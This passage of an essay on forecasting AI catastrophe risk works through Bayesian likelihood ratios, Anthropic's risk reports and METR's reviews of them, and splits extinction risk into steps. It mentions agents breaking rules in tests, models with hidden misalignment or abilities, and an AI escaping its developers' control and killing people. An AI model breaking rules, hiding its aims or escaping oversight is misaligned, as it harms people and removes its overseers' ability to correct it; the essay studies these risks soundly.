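A single strong piece of evidence can therefore turn a negligible risk into a serious one, so a low prior alone is not a reason to ignore it. But a likelihood ratio of 100 is hard to reach. If researchers would mistakenly report such a finding in 5% of worlds where AI is safe, the ratio can't exceed 20, and the probability stays at or below 2%.

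Minor incidents have much smaller likelihood ratios. Agents that break rules in tests are likely in a dangerous world, but also fairly likely in a safe one where developers find the problem and fix it. If the chances are 90% and 60%, the ratio is 1.5, and the probability of a dangerous world rises only from 0.1% to 0.15%. Counting related incidents as independent would be a serious error. Twenty separate updates of 1.5 would raise the probability from 0.1% to 77%, but twenty incidents with the same underlying cause justify little more than one update.

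The dispute about priors therefore becomes a dispute about likelihoods. Both sides can accept the same formula and still disagree about how often a safe world would produce the evidence we have. Nobody can observe a sample of worlds, so these likelihoods are also judgements, although experiments can inform them better than they can inform a prior based on medieval plagues.

### Evidence about today's systems

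AI companies' risk assessments rely mainly on causal arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk from misaligned models (those with aims their developers did not intend) through a series of claims. It argues, for example, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company's safeguards would probably stop many of the ways the models could cause a catastrophe.

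The argument still relies partly on a reference class, since one of its supporting claims is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Those earlier models are a much closer comparison than plagues or wars because they come from the same company and had similar training. But Anthropic acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, in which case earlier models would no longer be good evidence about newer ones.

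Anthropic's risk ratings have become somewhat less reassuring. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, says the company rated misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" in February. The commentary also says Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Words such as "low" do not correspond to fixed probabilities, so the ratings show that the assessed risk rose, but not how fast.

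Outside evaluators broadly agreed with the rating but had important reservations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged for METR that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

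The reason for a low risk rating matters more to a long-run forecast than the rating itself. If today's models are safe because they are well aligned, later ones may be too, but if they are safe because they can't yet do enough damage, that protection will disappear as they improve. Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, a low rating is only weak evidence of safety. For example, if the assessment would give a low rating in 95% of safe worlds and 80% of dangerous ones, that rating would lower an initial risk estimate of 10% only to 8.6%.

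The models are improving quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both findings count against treating the annual risk as constant, so the absence of a disaster in 2026 is only indirect evidence about the models of 2030.

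### Using history for parts of the estimate

Past disasters are more informative when a forecaster applies them to separate steps instead of the whole risk. *The Extinction Tournament* divides extinction by AI into three steps: people build human-level AI by 2100, the AI is misaligned and wants to kill everyone, and it succeeds. The record of AI forecasts is relevant to the first step, experiments on current models to the second, and the history of wars, plagues and displaced peoples to the third.

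Someone estimating the risk of a global catastrophe might give a 90% chance that advanced AI arrives, a 10% chance that it is dangerously misaligned and a 20% chance that more than a tenth of humanity dies as a result. Multiplying these gives 1.8%. Someone else who accepts the first and third figures but puts misalignment at 30% gets 5.4%. The separate figures at least show that the two disagree about misalignment, which a single number from each would not.

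The number of steps can bias the answer. People who are unsure tend to give each step a chance near 50%. Three steps at 50% produce 12.5%, while six produce 1.6%, even if the longer list describes the same events in more detail. Each later estimate also has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, which people easily forget. For example, an AI that had already escaped its developers' control would be more capable than today's models, so forecasters should not base the chance of stopping it on experience with today's models.

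A chain of steps also covers only one route to disaster. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic's report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and that this is not an exhaustive list of AI risks. A full estimate needs separate chains for misuse and for wars that AI makes more likely, plus an allowance for routes that nobody has described. History helps most with the chain for wars, because people have fought great wars before. It offers almost no help with the undescribed routes, so the allowance for them has to be a judgement.
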